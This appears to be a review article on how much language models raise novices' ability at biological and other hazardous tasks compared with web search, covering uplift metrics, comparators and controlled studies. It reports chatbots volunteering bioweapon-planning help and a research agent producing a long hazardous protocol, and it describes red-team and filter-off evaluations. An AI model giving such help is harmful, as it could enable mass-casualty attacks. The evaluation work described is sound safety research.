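# Uplift from Language Models on Hazardous-Information Tasks, Compared with Search

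## What uplift means and what it is compared with

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Their training text includes scientific literature, so they can explain virology or radiochemistry to anyone who asks. Much of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. AI companies and governments want to know whether access to a chatbot makes a person more able to do serious harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials than search engines, papers and videos already do. Researchers call any such increase in ability *uplift*.

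More exactly, uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that access to a model causes, over what the person achieves with the comparator. The comparator is whatever the control group may use, in most studies the internet without language models. For a task that people either complete or fail, there are two ways to write it:

- **Difference:** P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet alone)
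- **Ratio:** P(success with model and internet) ÷ P(success with internet alone)

P is the probability of success, which a study estimates as the share of participants who succeed. The ratio is also called the *risk ratio*, a term from medicine, although "risk" here means the chance of completing a task. If the model has no effect, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. When a task produces a score, average scores replace the probabilities.

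Others define uplift differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing usages. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK government's AI institute applies the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The formulas also allow uplift to be negative, although the word suggests a benefit. For example, a chatbot that misleads people can leave them worse off than a search engine would.

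### Ratio against difference

Which of two tasks shows more uplift can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. In an invented example, 2% of people succeed at a hard task with the internet alone and 4% succeed with the internet and a model, while on an easier task the figures are 40% and 60%. The model doubles the success rate on the hard task but adds only 2 percentage points, or 20 extra successes for every 1,000 people who try. On the easier task, it multiplies the success rate by only 1.5 but adds 20 points, or 200 extra successes per 1,000, ten times as many as on the hard task.

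Part of the reason is that a success rate can't exceed 100%, so a task with a 40% baseline can never show a ratio above 2.5, while a task with a 2% baseline could in principle reach 50. Large ratios therefore turn up most easily where almost nobody succeeds at baseline. The ratio also depends on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. If she counts failures, the hard task goes from 98% to 96% (a ratio of 0.98) and the easier one from 60% to 40% (0.67), so the easier task now shows the larger effect on the ratio scale too. The size of the difference is the same either way.

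Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nonetheless propose the ratio as the main measure. They argue that it has no units, so a study scored in percentages can be compared with one scored in items per minute, and that a layperson immediately understands "five times better". If nobody in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That interpretation is sound when the true baseline is zero, but it can mislead in a small study. If 5% of people could do the task with the internet alone, a control group of ten would still contain no successes about 60% of the time.

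The difference between the two success rates is a better guide to danger than their ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people. A ratio is of little use without its baseline, so it is sensible to report both success rates, from which readers can calculate either measure.

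### Three separate claims

People who say that a chatbot "helps with bioweapons" may mean that the model can produce hazardous content, that a person does better at some task with the model than without it, or that harm has become more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model that produces hazardous content may not improve anyone's performance, and better performance on a task may not make harm more likely.

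Developers can show that a model can produce hazardous content by questioning it and having specialists read the answers, a routine practice called red teaming. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises end as soon as harmful text appears, and that the reports seldom include a baseline for what a motivated person could have done with a web search. Measuring uplift requires giving people a task and comparing their results with those of a control group.

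*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, shows the gap between these two claims. In the study, 527 non-specialists wrote plans on paper, some with an unreleased model and some with an ordinary search engine, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which was which. In all four CBRN fields, the graders rated enough of the model-assisted work as expert-level instruction (from 19% in the biological field to 69% in the chemical) to pass the study's threshold of 10%. The improvement over search met the study's criterion for material uplift only in the radiological field, so in the other three, expert-level instruction did not come with a confirmed advantage of that size. Amazon says that it added safeguards before wider release and that the retested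 model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Even a solid finding of uplift does not settle the third claim, because harm also depends on how many people try, what other obstacles they face and what defenders do. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. Plenty of people already have the skill and do not want to use it for an attack. The worry is about people who have the motive but lack the skill, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

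### How the question arose

The most cited early attempt at an answer came from a classroom at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Students without a scientific background, together with instructors, formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a layperson cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models, and could also use search engines on their own devices. The groups reported that the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and pointed to published literature on how scientists make and obtain them. Soice, Rocha and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as someone credibly identified them, but acknowledged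 that the chatbots available then could not reliably take a non-expert through the whole process.

By the paper's own account, this was "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". It produced no detailed records and had no group working with the internet alone. The exercise supports the claim about hazardous content for the chatbots of early 2023, but it cannot support a claim about uplift, because nobody knows what the same students would have found in an hour of ordinary searching.

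The best-known criticism on this point is *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a long post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that warned against releasing highly capable models openly, and found that much of the cited evidence led back to the MIT exercise. The post sets two conditions for taking such a risk seriously. Under the "principle of substitution", there must be evidence that the model supplies information people cannot easily get elsewhere, from websites, textbooks or videos. Under the "blocker principle", there must be evidence that missing information is what holds would-be attackers back. If 99.9% of the difficulty lay in materials and practical work, even a perfect tutor could remove only the remaining 0.1%.

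1a3orn made the same complaint about a follow-up paper by Gopal and colleagues (2023), which had no group restricted to Google. The paper asked whether publishing the parameters of future models would put pandemic agents within many people's reach. Its defence was that models need not reveal anything secret, because they simplify information and save the reader from combing through many pages, and how easy a task is affects whether people attempt it. 1a3orn replied that if effective web search had arrived only in 2020, the same argument could be made against it by replacing "language models" with "Google search", and few people would accept that as grounds for a ban.

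That is a good argument against banning a tool merely because it makes information easier to find, but it does not show that the tool helps only a little. The post's evidence on that point was "a handful of Google searches" by its author, who judged most of the alarming material easy to find. Neither those searches nor the classroom exercise was a controlled test.

Replies to the post conceded much of its argument. One commenter, who worked at SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit with which several authors on both papers were affiliated, agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased risk, and asked for a version of the follow-up with a control group. Others objected that the serious worry had always been about future models. One drew a parallel with programming, where a person who wants a custom web application could spend many hours learning to build it from free material,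 but would now ask ChatGPT. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher whom Transformer interviewed more than two years later, made the same point about effort. He saw "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesized answer and having to hunt for the pieces, though only a comparison can show how much that difference matters.

The dispute acquired a common vocabulary in early 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wrote about open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download and whose developer therefore cannot control later use. They argued that the figure to look for is *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Their framework has six steps:

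1. Name the threat, including who would act and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Produce evidence of the added risk, given the first three.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Uplift studies supply part of the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier analyses of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biosecurity, and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be right, but does not by itself demonstrate an increase in risk. They also noted that two controlled studies, from RAND and OpenAI, had recently found that language models gave no significant gain over the internet in access to information for biological attacks, and that information might not be the main barrier.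 Both studies tested models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

An acknowledged limit of the framework is that it measures added risk but offers no way to weigh it against the benefits of a release. The framework also leaves the analyst to choose the reference point, which may be web search, a closed model or even a hypothetical situation.

### The choice of comparator

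The choice of comparator can completely change the answer. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers. It compares one hypothetical group of novices, who succeed 50% of the time with a new model, against five possible comparators.

| Comparator | Success rate with the comparator | Uplift, in percentage points | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided memory | 5% | +45 | How much more can a person do with the model than with nothing? |
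| Ordinary search | 20% | +30 | What does the model add to the web without AI? |
| Search with AI summaries | 30% | +20 | What does it add to a present-day search engine? |
| Models already released | 45% | +5 | What does one more release add? |
| A human expert | 60% | −10 | How close does a novice with the model come to a trained person? |

Each of these figures would correctly describe the same model. Unaided memory is the least useful comparator for questions of misuse, because anyone planning harm can use a browser, and it makes the model's uplift look largest. Ordinary search is the usual comparator, but it has become harder to provide now that search engines write their own AI summaries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that these summaries can expose the control group to the language-model help being tested.

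Comparing a new model with those already released is useful to a company that wants to know what its own launch would change. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some developers' safety frameworks now allow weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with less protection. However, a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds little compared with the models before it.

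Comparing novices who use a model with human experts measures the level the novices reach, but not how much the model contributed to it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had models with both novices and experts who had only the internet. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only novices, and they beat the experts on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

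### Users, tasks and statistics

A *novice* is a participant with little or no training in the field being tested, though the exact criteria vary by study. Zhang and colleagues required participants to have little or no experience with complex biological experiments. For biological tasks, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course but excluded anyone who had finished a life sciences degree. An *expert* has advanced training or long experience in the field. Results for one group do not carry over to the other, because experts start from a higher baseline and need different help.

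Studies differ just as much in the tasks they set. People complete a *text task* on paper or on screen, for example by answering a question or writing a protocol. Papers often call this work "in silico". In a *wet lab*, participants handle real biological or chemical materials, which also takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience over eight weeks in a real laboratory. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a fourfold gain on screen, so an uplift figure should always be quoted together with the kind of task.

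Both comparisons must account for chance and for hidden differences between groups. In a *randomized controlled trial*, researchers assign participants at random to the model or the comparator, so that talent, motivation and schooling differ between the groups only by chance. If the groups' performance then differs by more than chance would explain, access to the model is the likely cause.

A *confidence interval* shows how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. Researchers construct a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the ratio of 4.16 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87. All of it lies above 1, the value that means no difference, so chance alone is a poor explanation. The laboratory trial gave a ratio of 0.79 with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the model could have cut success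 to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. Researchers call such a result "not statistically significant", which means that the data don't show whether the model helped or hurt, though many readers take it to mean that the model made no difference.

The reason is that only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and with so few successes it is low. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the 6.6% baseline more often than it would detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety studies large enough to have 95% power for the smallest effect that would matter, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*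 recommends guarding more strictly against false alarms, by requiring a significance level of 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05 before anyone announces a new effect. A study can meet both standards only by recruiting many more participants.

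## How a generated answer differs from search results

1a3orn's principle of substitution concerns whether a model supplies anything that people can't easily get elsewhere. For a single fact, such as the temperature that kills yeast, it usually doesn't. But most practical tasks need many facts, and somebody has to find them, decide which to trust and fit them together. A language model does much of this work, which a search engine mostly leaves to the user. If a model gives any uplift with public information, it most likely comes from doing this work.

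### Seven steps from question to result

The table divides a practical information task into steps. It compares an ordinary search engine, without AI summaries, with a chatbot.

| Step | Search engine | Language model | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what to ask | Matches short queries to pages and suggests completions | Accepts a long, vague description and can propose a better question | Having a goal and mentioning the details that matter |
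| Finding sources | Returns a ranked list of links with snippets | Answers from what it learned in training, or runs searches itself | With search, opening and reading pages; with a model, very little |
| Judging sources | Favours authoritative pages and shows who published them | Usually gives one answer, with few signs of where it came from | With search, comparing pages; with a model, deciding whether to believe the answer |
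| Understanding jargon | Finds definitions, one term at a time | Explains terms in context, as simply as the user likes | Noticing that she has misunderstood something |
| Combining pieces | Helps only if somebody has already published the combination | Writes a single ordered answer | With search, nearly everything; with a model, spotting gaps and contradictions |
| Adapting to one's situation | Finds pages about similar situations | Adjusts quantities, times and methods to the user's description | Describing the situation correctly |
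| Diagnosing failure | Finds lists of common causes | Asks about symptoms and proposes a likely cause and a test | Observing, carrying out the test and reporting the result |

A beginner's first loaf of bread comes out flat and heavy. Her recipe was written for white flour and a warm kitchen, but she used wholemeal flour and her kitchen is at 17°C. She doesn't know that either detail matters, so she types "why didn't my bread rise" into a search engine.

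Short queries like hers are normal. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, examined Bing searches from 2022 that mentioned any of 25 popular SUVs. In 63% of them, the user named one vehicle and none of the attributes buyers most often look up, such as length or cargo space. Fewer than 1% named two vehicles. People have some reason to search this way. Long or complicated queries often give poor results in a traditional search engine, so users end up splitting a problem into simpler ones. With a chatbot, the baker can type in the whole story, including the cold kitchen, without knowing which detail matters.

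A baker whose bread didn't rise searches for the reason and finds a flour company's help page, a baking forum and several videos. Most give old yeast as the cause, and one mentions cold kitchens. She has to go through them all, but she can see that they disagree and where each explanation came from. A chatbot might tell her straight away that the kitchen was too cold. That saves her the reading, but she may never learn that other bakers would have checked the yeast first.

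The pages also use terms such as "bulk fermentation" and "75% hydration", and she may have to search for each one. A chatbot can explain both in the sentence where they occur. This help has limits. A reporter for Transformer looked up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could not make sense of the results despite having a PhD in neuroscience. The reporter wrote that Claude could have explained the terms, but that putting together enough information to do anything with the protein would have taken exhausting effort without more expertise.

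The two tools differ most in their ability to combine and adapt information. One page explains that yeast works slowly in the cold, and another that wholemeal flour absorbs more water, but perhaps no page covers this recipe with this flour in a kitchen at 17°C. The chatbot can combine these facts and tell her to add some water and wait until the dough has doubled in size, however long that takes.

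Suppose the second loaf fails too. A search engine will find her a list of ten common causes. A chatbot can suggest stirring some yeast into warm water with a little sugar. If the mixture foams within about ten minutes, the yeast is alive and the cause is something else. Neither tool can feel whether the dough is ready, and the chatbot relies on her to do the yeast test and report it accurately. If she used nearly boiling water and called it "warm", the heat killed the yeast, but the chatbot will probably tell her to buy a fresh packet.

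Bread is a favourable case for the chatbot because people have written a great deal about failed loaves. Its answers are likely to be worse on a subject with thin or scattered documentation. Search results will be worse too, so it is hard to predict which tool's results will decline more.

### Answers for one person's situation

This kind of advice already makes up a large part of chatbot use. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, meaning how-to advice, was the most common use at 28.8%, followed by requests for information at 24.4%.

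Part of the tailoring comes from the conversation. The baker can ask "what if I only have an hour?" without repeating the recipe, because the chatbot works from everything she has already typed. Keeping that context from one query to the next is technically hard for traditional search engines. Many chatbots also accept photographs. A picture of the cut loaf may show a tight, gummy crumb that she wouldn't have thought to describe or known how to. She could get the same help from a person on a baking forum, if someone experienced was there and willing.

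A chatbot can also raise points the user didn't ask about. It might warn the baker that her next loaf will need longer in the oven if she adds water. This matters most to novices, since people can't search for solutions to problems they don't know they have.

The best-known account of such unrequested help in a hazardous field comes from David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot before its release. He told the New York Times in April 2026 that the chatbot had helped plan a biological attack and was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it" (article republished by The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). The company added some safeguards after his tests, but Relman considered them insufficient.

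Relman's account is good evidence that a model can volunteer hazardous points, including some that surprise a specialist. It is much weaker evidence about novices. Relman's own questions presumably set the level of the conversation, and he could tell a sound suggestion from a foolish one. Transformer's reporter thought that models help mainly people "who know what to ask for". Relman's experience suggests that a model can also raise some of the questions a user didn't think to ask, but it shows this only for a user who already knew a great deal. He also didn't compare the model with any other source, and a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the product, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

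Opinions differed on conversations that other specialists had with chatbots and gave to the Times. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the chats did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who had once worked in a high-security US laboratory, thought the chats with logistical detail could help skilled biologists brainstorm and refine a plan. Both views could be right, because an answer too sketchy for a novice to follow may still give an expert an idea.

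### How public facts can add up to a hazard

Google defended some of these chats by saying that the information in them was publicly available. Governments faced a similar argument long before chatbots, when they had to decide whether a collection of harmless documents could be secret. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not reveal and that meets the ordinary standard for classification.

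*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US classification practice that first appeared as an article in 1992, argues against classifying a collection of items when none of them is secret. An adversary can collect the items himself, so classifying the collection costs money and protects nothing. It reasons that because releasing one unclassified item does zero damage, the total damage from releasing many is also zero.

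However, the chapter makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added judgement. A clerk can produce a table of road distances between cities from public maps, so such a table should stay unclassified. In a technical handbook or review article, a specialist has picked out the reliable information or commented on its quality, and that judgement may deserve classification even if the underlying facts do not.

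A page of search results is closer to the clerk's table, although ranking pages involves some selection. A generated answer is closer to the review article because the model leaves some things out, puts the rest in order and often recommends one method over another. Its choices may be worse than a specialist's, but the chapter treats this kind of contribution as new information.

Help that makes little difference on any single piece of information can make a large difference overall when a task needs every piece. Suppose, for illustration, that a task requires ten pieces of public information and that a novice has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the ten are independent, her chance of getting them all right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Help that raises one piece to 95% lifts this only to about 13%, but help that raises all ten to 95% lifts it to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Assessing the pieces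 one at a time would miss most of this gain. Small error rates still compound, so even with 95% accuracy on each piece she would fail about four times in ten.

Much of the disagreement is about who the adversary is. The chapter tells officials to assume that anyone who receives a document is highly qualified in the field and knows all the related unclassified material. That assumption is sensible for a foreign intelligence service, whose analysts would gain little from a compilation. But the same compilation could help a novice a great deal, because she lacks that expertise.

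The chapter also rejects classifying compilations solely because they took great effort to produce. One reason it gives is that copyright and trade secret law mostly reward originality, not labour. That reasoning is a poor guide to uplift, where saving a person months of work may be the effect that matters.

It is hard to say when a compilation becomes sensitive, even for people who accept that it can. The chapter describes a 1982 case in which a newspaper reporter asked the US Army for readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units. A district court ordered their release, partly because different people could have requested the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision, accepting the Army's argument that the full set was more sensitive than its parts. The chapter also cites a hypothetical in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations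 of all 500 are secret. Nobody can say whether a list of 23 locations should be secret, or a list of 498. Anyone deciding how much of an answer a chatbot may give faces the same problem.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates data hazards, which come from specific details such as a weapon's blueprint, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to act on. He adds attention hazards, which arise when somebody points out an especially potent possibility, even one that is already public. Because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the most effective. Anything that narrows the options shortens this search, including a chatbot that ranks them on request.

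*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* applies similar reasoning to scientific writing. The paper deliberately omits citations from one paragraph, on the grounds that every link to a public hazard makes dangerous details slightly easier to find. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that biological information is increasingly a bigger security concern than biological materials, and that anyone disclosing it should consider how much it would help good and bad actors. That test is hard to apply to the synthesis of published research, because honest researchers depend on review articles every day.

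All of this explains how a generated answer could be more hazardous than its sources, but not how often it is. In addition, Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and chatbots produce a lot of false information.

### Errors, lost sources and overreliance

A false statement from a language model usually reads as smoothly as a true one. On the web, a reader has some reason to doubt a misspelt page on an unknown site, and a second page may contradict it. A generated answer often lacks both warnings. Even when it includes links, its citations may be unreliable. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this happens: a chatbot may cite a page that merely cites the original, attribute an invented claim to a real source, or invent the source.

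Spatharioti and colleagues tested how this affects people's decisions. In their first experiment, 90 online workers in the United States imagined they were buying vehicles for a delivery service. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length. The researchers randomly gave each worker either a search engine built on Bing or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose but could not hold a conversation. For the last task, they deliberately included a vehicle whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong.

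| Result | Traditional search | LLM-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Average complexity of a query (out of 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Correct choices, four easy tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, task where the model tended to err | 93% | 47% |

Compared with search, the LLM-based tool halved the time people took on the easy tasks, and the small difference in accuracy was well within chance. On the last task, it halved the success rate. Of the 51 people with the LLM-based tool, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of these got a wrong answer and accepted it. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's central question unchanged. The 11 people who used four or more queries all received correct information and chose correctly. Nobody who got a wrong answer tried to check it with another query. Both groups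 rated their results as about equally reliable, but people enjoyed the LLM-based tool much more, giving it an average of 4.41 out of 5, against 3.10 for search.

Using the tool raises accuracy by 3 percentage points on an easy task and lowers it by 46 on a hard one, so if accuracy is all that matters, about 94% of tasks would have to be easy for the tool to be worth using. The true figure could be quite different, because the 3-point gain may be chance and the loss comes from one vehicle that the researchers chose for its known error. They also ran the experiment in spring 2023, with a model that could neither search the web nor cite sources. Current chatbots would make fewer mistakes on such a question.

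The comparison also favored traditional search in one respect, because searches often led people to web pages that already compared the two vehicles. These people didn't have to combine the information themselves. Such a page is unlikely to exist for an unusual question. Spatharioti and colleagues expect language models to have a larger advantage in open-ended research, which their experiment did not test.

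People still accept wrong answers from models newer than those of 2023. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, participants answered questions about videos, some of them with an AI assistant. A helpful assistant raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points and reduced the time taken by up to 25%. An assistant that gave deceptive answers lowered accuracy by 29.1 points for short videos and 32.5 for long ones, mainly because people skipped the video and relied on the AI.

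Training helps people notice errors, but the model's accuracy matters too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on medical questions, first unaided and then with a model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Because the baseline was unaided memory, the result can't show what the model would have added to an ordinary search.

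Spatharioti and colleagues also found a partial remedy in their second experiment. The 120 participants used a similar tool built on GPT-3, and for some of them it highlighted in red any numbers to which the model had assigned a low probability. On the task where the model tended to err, accuracy was 26% without highlighting and 53% with red highlighting. A version that also marked the more probable numbers in green reached 58%. Most of the improvement came from people who queried the tool again after seeing a number highlighted in red.

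For hazardous tasks, overreliance on a model works against the person who wants to cause harm. A mistake presented confidently in the middle of a plan can leave a novice worse off than an hour of confused searching, and in a real laboratory she may not discover it until much later. But a safety case should not rely heavily on this protection, because it shrinks as models become more accurate.

### Search engines that write and chatbots that search

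The seven-step comparison was between a search engine and a separate language model, but most current products combine the two. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation*. As Sadeddine and colleagues describe it, the system finds web documents that match the user's query, adds them to the prompt, and has the model write its answer from them. Google places such answers above its ordinary results, and Bing, DuckDuckGo and Brave have similar features. ChatGPT and other chatbots can search the web too.

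A research agent splits a broad question into smaller ones, searches, reads what it finds, searches again to fill the gaps and then writes a long report. The user may type only one query. One scientist told the Times that he had asked Google's Deep Research, an agent of this kind, for a hazardous protocol and received about 8,000 words of instructions. Not all of the instructions were accurate, but he thought they could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer that request.

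Retrieval should reduce some of the problems that synthesis creates, since an answer with links gives the user something to check. In the study of physicians, an answer was significantly more likely to be correct when participants judged that at least one of its cited sources supported it. The benefit depends on people opening the links, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) concludes from earlier research that overreliance appears to persist even when users have a chatbot and web search side by side.

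How an assistant presents its findings may matter as much as whether it searches. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking factual claims with various kinds of AI help, using claims on which the model had low confidence. When the assistant showed only the evidence it had found, alongside search results, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the model had judged correctly and did not measurably fall on claims it had misjudged. Showing the model's verdict helped more when the verdict was right but reduced accuracy when it was wrong. A tool can therefore find sources for users and still let them judge the claims themselves.

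This mixture makes "search" an imprecise name for the comparison condition in an uplift study. To interpret the study, a reader needs to know which of the seven steps each group's tools could perform.

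## Studies in which novices answer expert questions

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave their control group ordinary web search with Google's AI summaries switched off. The other group had the web plus several chatbots, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could send one request an hour to the Deep Research agent. The control group therefore had to find, judge and combine information themselves, while the other group could hand most of that work to the AI tools.

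### The participants and the questions

The study had two groups of participants. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering, in subjects such as English, film and communications. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from question to question, so that each person's results with models could be compared with their own results without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single coding task.

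The tasks came from eight sets, the best known of which is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions for it, based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322. Each describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

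SecureBio built two more tests in the same style, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT). In all three tests, the participant has to mark all and only the correct statements in a list of four to ten. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

The other five sets were World Class Biology, which asks for written answers that only a few specialists would know; LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills; some questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test; ABC-Bench, a group of three coding tasks; and one long virology design task. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the design task. Every half hour, they wrote down their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

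### The scores behind the ratio

Novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. The table gives the average scores that Zhang and colleagues report in their text; a dash means they report none there.

| Task set | Internet only | Internet and models | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | Experts 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | Experts 31.0%; models alone 41.1% on average |
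| MBCT | – | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%; models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | Models alone 10.7% on average, 21.1% at best |
| ABC-Bench, task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Zhang and colleagues present their headline figure of 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy, but it is probably an odds ratio, because they describe its confidence interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. The ratio of these percentages is roughly 3.4, while the ratio of the odds is about 3.9 with these rounded numbers, which is closer to 4.16. The novices with models were therefore probably about three and a half times as accurate as the control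 group. They gained 12 percentage points in accuracy but still got more than four in five answers wrong.

Which of the two pathogen tests shows more uplift also depends on the measure. The VCT has the larger ratio (5.4, against 4.0 for the HPCT), but the HPCT has the larger difference (31 points, against 23 for the VCT).

The control group scored low on the VCT partly because of how the test was made. SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and Zhang and colleagues then gave the remaining questions to non-experts with a web search. This group was bound to do badly, which pushed the ratio up. The filter made sense for its original purpose of giving models a hard test. It also makes the VCT a good test of 1a3orn's principle of substitution, because it measures whether models help where searching fails, and they clearly did. But the result doesn't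 show how many of the problems in a real project are of this kind. If most of them can be solved with an ordinary search, the overall uplift is much smaller than the VCT suggests.

The control group's scores hardly changed between the first half hour and the last, while people with models kept improving on most sets. One control participant wrote that the available sources were far too complex to understand, which suggests that jargon was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of pages. People with models were also more confident throughout, but they were overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group.

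### Models alone against novices with models

On most sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who used models. The gap was widest on the MBCT, where the novices scored about half as much as a model alone.

The participants' notes suggest that one reason was too little trust in the models. According to a language model's classification of the notes, 83.1% of participants with models had tried to check the models' answers, and 51.9% had been unsure which model to believe. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A person who can't judge an answer will sometimes reject a correct one, and this probably lowered participants' accuracy somewhat. In the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people instead lost accuracy by trusting the tool too much. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the model or the person is more often right.

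The clearest exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where the novices with models beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that some participants discovered the test's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early. The result also comes from only 18 questions, so it is weak evidence for any theory about how people and models work together.

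If a model alone outscores the people using it, the measured uplift is below what the same model could deliver. A novice who copied out the model's answer every time would match the model's score. The newer scores matter for this reason. OpenAI's o3, which was among the best models the participants had, scored 43.8% on the full VCT. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off:

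| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release | Share of questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | None |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | None |
| World Class Biology | 53.2% | 4.9% |

On the first three tests, the model beat every human expert who had taken them. On World Class Biology, it beat all but one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio now posts its results on a public dashboard and reports that scores are still rising. These scores make it likely that a novice would gain more today than in mid-2025, but they all come from models working alone, and how much more a novice would gain depends on how people use the models.

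### Whether safeguards got in the way

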